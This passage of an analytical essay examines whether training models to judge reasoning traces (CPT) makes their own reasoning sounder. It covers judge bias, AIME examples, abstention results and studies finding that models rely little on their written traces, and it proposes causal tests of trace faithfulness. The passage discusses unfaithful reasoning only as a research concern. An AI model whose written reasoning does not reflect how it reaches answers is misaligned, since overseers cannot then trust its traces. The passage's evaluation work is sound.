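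Some of the verdicts are also missing from the published counts. Li and colleagues report that 434 pairs reached a consensus, but the wins and ties they list add up to only 341.

The even split on right answers doesn't show how many of those answers came from flawed reasoning, because both traces in a pair may be sound and the judge can still prefer the tidier one. Ding and colleagues measured the flawed share directly in other models, but it appears no one has done this for CPT. Still, if CPT had made traces like B much rarer, we would expect it to win more than half of these pairs.

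### The rotated parabola

In one published example, one reasoning trace wins the comparison even though both reach wrong answers. In the problem, from AIME 2025, the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60° counterclockwise about the origin. The original and rotated curves cross once in the fourth quadrant, at a point whose y-coordinate has the form (a − √b)/c, and the task is to find a + b + c. The correct y-coordinate is (3 − √57)/2, so the answer is 62.

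CPT+RL reversed the rotation and substituted the result into the original equation, which gave:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

This equation is correct, but the trace then gave y as (5 − √61)/3 and answered 69. SFT+RL also set up the rotation but got a coefficient wrong, abandoned the equation, tried some numerical values and jumped to 70. The judge preferred CPT+RL's trace in seven of eight verdicts, mainly because SFT+RL had not justified its conclusion.

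That preference is reasonable. Li and colleagues describe CPT+RL's error as a late slip in the final form, but it is more serious than that. The equation factors into:

(x² + √3x − 4)(3x² − √3x − 10) = 0

The first factor gives the correct y-coordinate, about −2.27. CPT+RL's value is about −0.94, which doesn't match any solution of its own equation, so its conclusion is as unsupported as SFT+RL's. CPT+RL's trace is still the better of the two, because a reader could finish the problem from its working.

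### Can we trust the judge?

The judge applied the same criteria it had used to label CPT's training data. CPT+RL had trained on about 70,000 of the judge's analyses and SFT+RL on none, so the study may partly measure how well CPT+RL learned this judge's preferences. CPT trains a policy to write verdicts, not to imitate the winning traces, so a reliable preference for CPT+RL's traces would still suggest that the judge's standards had carried over from judging to solving. It would not show that those standards identify sound reasoning.

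The human check of the teacher used 100 other pairs. The three annotators reached a majority label on 95 pairs, and the teacher matched that label on 62 of those 95 (65%). Any two annotators agreed on 75 to 83% of the pairs. The check also included 45 pairs with exactly one right answer, an easier kind of case that the 600-pair study does not include.

The teacher's tendency to judge one of two similar traces better matters more here, because the traces in every pair either both succeed or both fail. When both fail, the teacher also tends to favour the answer closer to the correct number, even if the argument for it is unsound. In the parabola example, the correct answer is 62, so 69 is closer than 70.

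In another published example, the judge's preference came down to a small difference between two sound traces. The task is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Both models reduced this to finding when b + 7 divides 56, and both reached the correct answer of 70. CPT+RL worked with remainders, while SFT+RL first replaced b + 7 with x. The judge preferred the CPT+RL trace for being more concise.

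### Longer traces and early refusals

Li and colleagues also checked whether the judge preferred longer traces. The two models' traces were similar in length, averaging 10,367 characters for CPT+RL and 9,767 for SFT+RL. CPT+RL's trace was the longer one in 48% of its wins, and SFT+RL's was the longer one in 42% of its wins, which rules out a general preference for length.

Length still predicted the result well within each group. When both answers were right, CPT+RL won 82.7% of pairs where its trace was much shorter and 20.0% of pairs where its trace was much longer. When both were wrong, it won 96.2% of pairs where its trace was much longer.

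Li and colleagues read some of these last pairs and found that SFT+RL had usually given up early, with either "I don't know" or a one-line forced answer, while CPT+RL had made a serious attempt. A serious attempt contains more reasoning to assess, but a model that can't solve a problem is arguably more trustworthy if it says "I don't know" than if it gives a wrong answer. The judge's preference for CPT+RL in these cases rewards persistence, which is hard to reconcile with CPT's aim of helping models notice when they should decline.

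The judge's written reasons provide better evidence of a difference in soundness. When both answers were wrong, the judge criticized SFT+RL's losing traces more for unsupported claims and CPT+RL's more for wandering. The word "unjustified" appeared about 1.4 times per losing SFT+RL trace and 0.9 times per losing CPT+RL trace, while "detour" appeared 0.5 and 1.4 times, respectively. When both answers were right, the clearest difference was that the judge praised CPT+RL's winning traces more often for being direct.

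### When documents disagree

Choosing between conflicting sources resembles choosing between two traces, so CPT might help with that too. The test with retrieved documents provides some evidence, because it also includes questions that have an answer. Judging from the reported averages, the documents agree on about 166 of these questions, and some are out of date on the other 62. The table gives the percentage of correct responses over eight attempts per question. Declining to answer counts as correct when there is no agreed answer.

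| 4B model | RL step | Documents agree | Some out of date | No agreed answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+RL | 166 | 76.7 | 57.3 | 31.6 | 51.4 |
| Abs-RL | 40 | 75.5 | 57.5 | 39.0 | 54.7 |
| CPT+RL | 140 | 80.4 | 61.5 | 35.1 | 55.1 |

CPT+RL did better than SFT+RL on every kind of question. Questions with outdated documents are the closest to a comparison of traces, since the model has to decide which account to trust. CPT+RL led by 4.2 points on these, but that is a difference of fewer than three questions out of 62.

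The models were taken from different steps of reinforcement learning. SFT+RL and CPT+RL had similar amounts of reinforcement learning, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. Abs-RL came from step 40 of a run that started from an SFT+RL model. CPT+RL leads Abs-RL by 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to mean much.

CPT+RL was also inconsistent. It declined to answer at least once in eight attempts on 67.8% of the questions with no agreed answer, but in only 35.1% of all attempts on them. Li and colleagues see the first figure as a sign that the model has learned when to abstain. Together, though, the two figures mean that the model often answered a question that it declined on another attempt. The test scores only the final response, so it can't show whether the reasoning was sound.

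### Fewer uses of "but" and "wait"

Duo and colleagues took a drop in words such as "but" and "wait" as a sign that their model was backtracking less. In their example, this model and one trained with ordinary RLVR both find the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The ordinary RLVR model reaches the answer, (3, π/2), then checks it by converting back, rejects other angles, and goes over whether the angle should be in degrees. It uses "but" seven times, and only the first introduces a real difficulty, that the usual formula would divide by zero. The model trained first to judge reasoning goes straight to the answer and never uses "but". Both traces are sound. The second is much easier to read, but it leaves out the check, which would matter more on a problem where the model was likely to make a mistake.

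The words they counted include "while", "still" and "yet", which often have nothing to do with changing direction. The shift in style during the judging stage is also hard to interpret, because Duo and colleagues don't say whether the outputs they measured were verdicts or solutions. If the outputs were verdicts, the new style might not extend to the model's own solutions.

To interpret a drop in words like "wait", we need to know whether the behaviour they signal goes with correct answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, investigated this with 15,282 traces from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked whether each trace showed nine kinds of behaviour. For each behaviour b, they then calculated its lift:

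Lift(b) = P(correct if b is present) − P(correct if b is absent)

Hard questions produce more hesitation and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question, sampling eight for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. The table gives the results for language models in percentage points. The same-question figures are for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Behaviour | Lift, all questions | Difference on the same question |
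|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |

The first three behaviours were much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, while the last was about equally common in both. A model could therefore express less doubt without losing accuracy, but losing self-correction might make it less accurate. "But" and "wait" can signal any of the first three behaviours, so Duo and colleagues' word counts don't show which of them their model dropped. A count of self-corrections would be better evidence.

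The high figures for well-fitted confidence should be read with some caution because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it judged whether confidence matched the strength of the reasoning. It may have been more likely to rate reasoning as strong when the answer was right. As evidence against this bias, it marked confidence as well fitted in only 3.4% of the language models' lucky guesses, compared with 95.9% of their sound traces. However, GPT-4o also decided which traces were lucky guesses and which were sound.

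Nyandwi and colleagues also report that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite a flaw in the trace. On MATH-500, this happened in 40.8% of flawed traces from reasoning models and 17.8% of those from ordinary models. They call this recovery, but their list of flaws includes lucky guesses and reasoning made up to fit an answer, so Trace B would count as a recovery although it never corrects its mistake. A higher recovery rate is therefore not evidence of sounder reasoning. In addition, none of the models in the study had been trained to judge traces.

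### Better traces, less reliance on them

Even a sound trace may have little effect on the model's answer, as the causal-importance tests showed. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can make traces more useful while the model relies on them less. The study trained Qwen2.5-VL models to write out their reasoning about a picture and then score its quality. The reward depended only on how well the scores matched human ratings.

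They then kept the picture the same and replaced the trace. The table shows the correlation between the model's and humans' rankings of the pictures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The results are for one of the two reward designs, on new pictures from the dataset used in training.

| Model giving the score | Source of the trace | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | itself | 0.60 | 0.58 |
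| Original | itself, for another picture | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Original | trained model | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Trained | itself | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Trained | itself, for another picture | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Trained | original model | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The original models scored far better when given the trained models' traces, so training made the traces more useful. But the trained 7B model depended little on its own traces. It did almost as well with the original model's traces, and a trace about the wrong picture lowered its correlation only from 0.89 to 0.81. The trained 32B model depended more on its traces, but still less than the original had.

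The models also relied little on the trace in two further tests. Replacing the trace with filler or shuffling its words changed the correlation by at most 0.05, even for the original models. So the models could score a picture without a meaningful trace, although the original ones followed a misleading trace when they had one. Li, Zhu and colleagues also shifted the internal representation at the end of the trace in the direction associated with higher or lower quality, which changed the correlation by no more than 0.005.

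The result may not carry over to mathematics. A model scoring a picture still has the picture as input and may need no intermediate steps, while a long calculation is hard to do without writing it down. Yu and colleagues found that a model relied more on the trace when they trained it on the hardest MATH problems. The image study also tested how models use traces when giving an answer, so the traces could still have mattered during training.

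The study does show why a judge's opinion of the text isn't enough. Even if independent experts preferred CPT+RL's traces, the model might be reaching its answers in a way the traces don't describe. A sound-looking trace would then be little help in deciding whether to trust the answer.

### Causal tests that no one has run on these models

No published study appears to have tested whether a model trained by comparing traces depends on its own traces more or less than an ordinary model does. The same is true of Duo and colleagues' model. Three existing kinds of test would be informative:

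- **Cutting the trace short.** Yu and colleagues' causal-importance test would show how much CPT+RL's answers depend on the later parts of its traces.
- **Exchanging traces.** SFT+RL would finish from CPT+RL's trace with the final answer removed, and CPT+RL from SFT+RL's. If SFT+RL became more accurate, CPT+RL's traces would contain more useful reasoning. If CPT+RL lost nothing, it would not need them.
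- **Changing a step.** Someone could alter trace A so that 64 ÷ 16 comes out as 5 and ask the model for an answer at once. An answer of 1/5 would show that it followed the trace. An answer of 1/4 would be harder to interpret, because the model could have ignored the trace or silently corrected it.

The last test could also be applied to abstention, where CPT's gains are clearest. In the question about the dog's medicine, the model might write that the weight is missing before declining to give a dose. If someone deleted that sentence and the model still declined, the written reasoning would not have caused the refusal.
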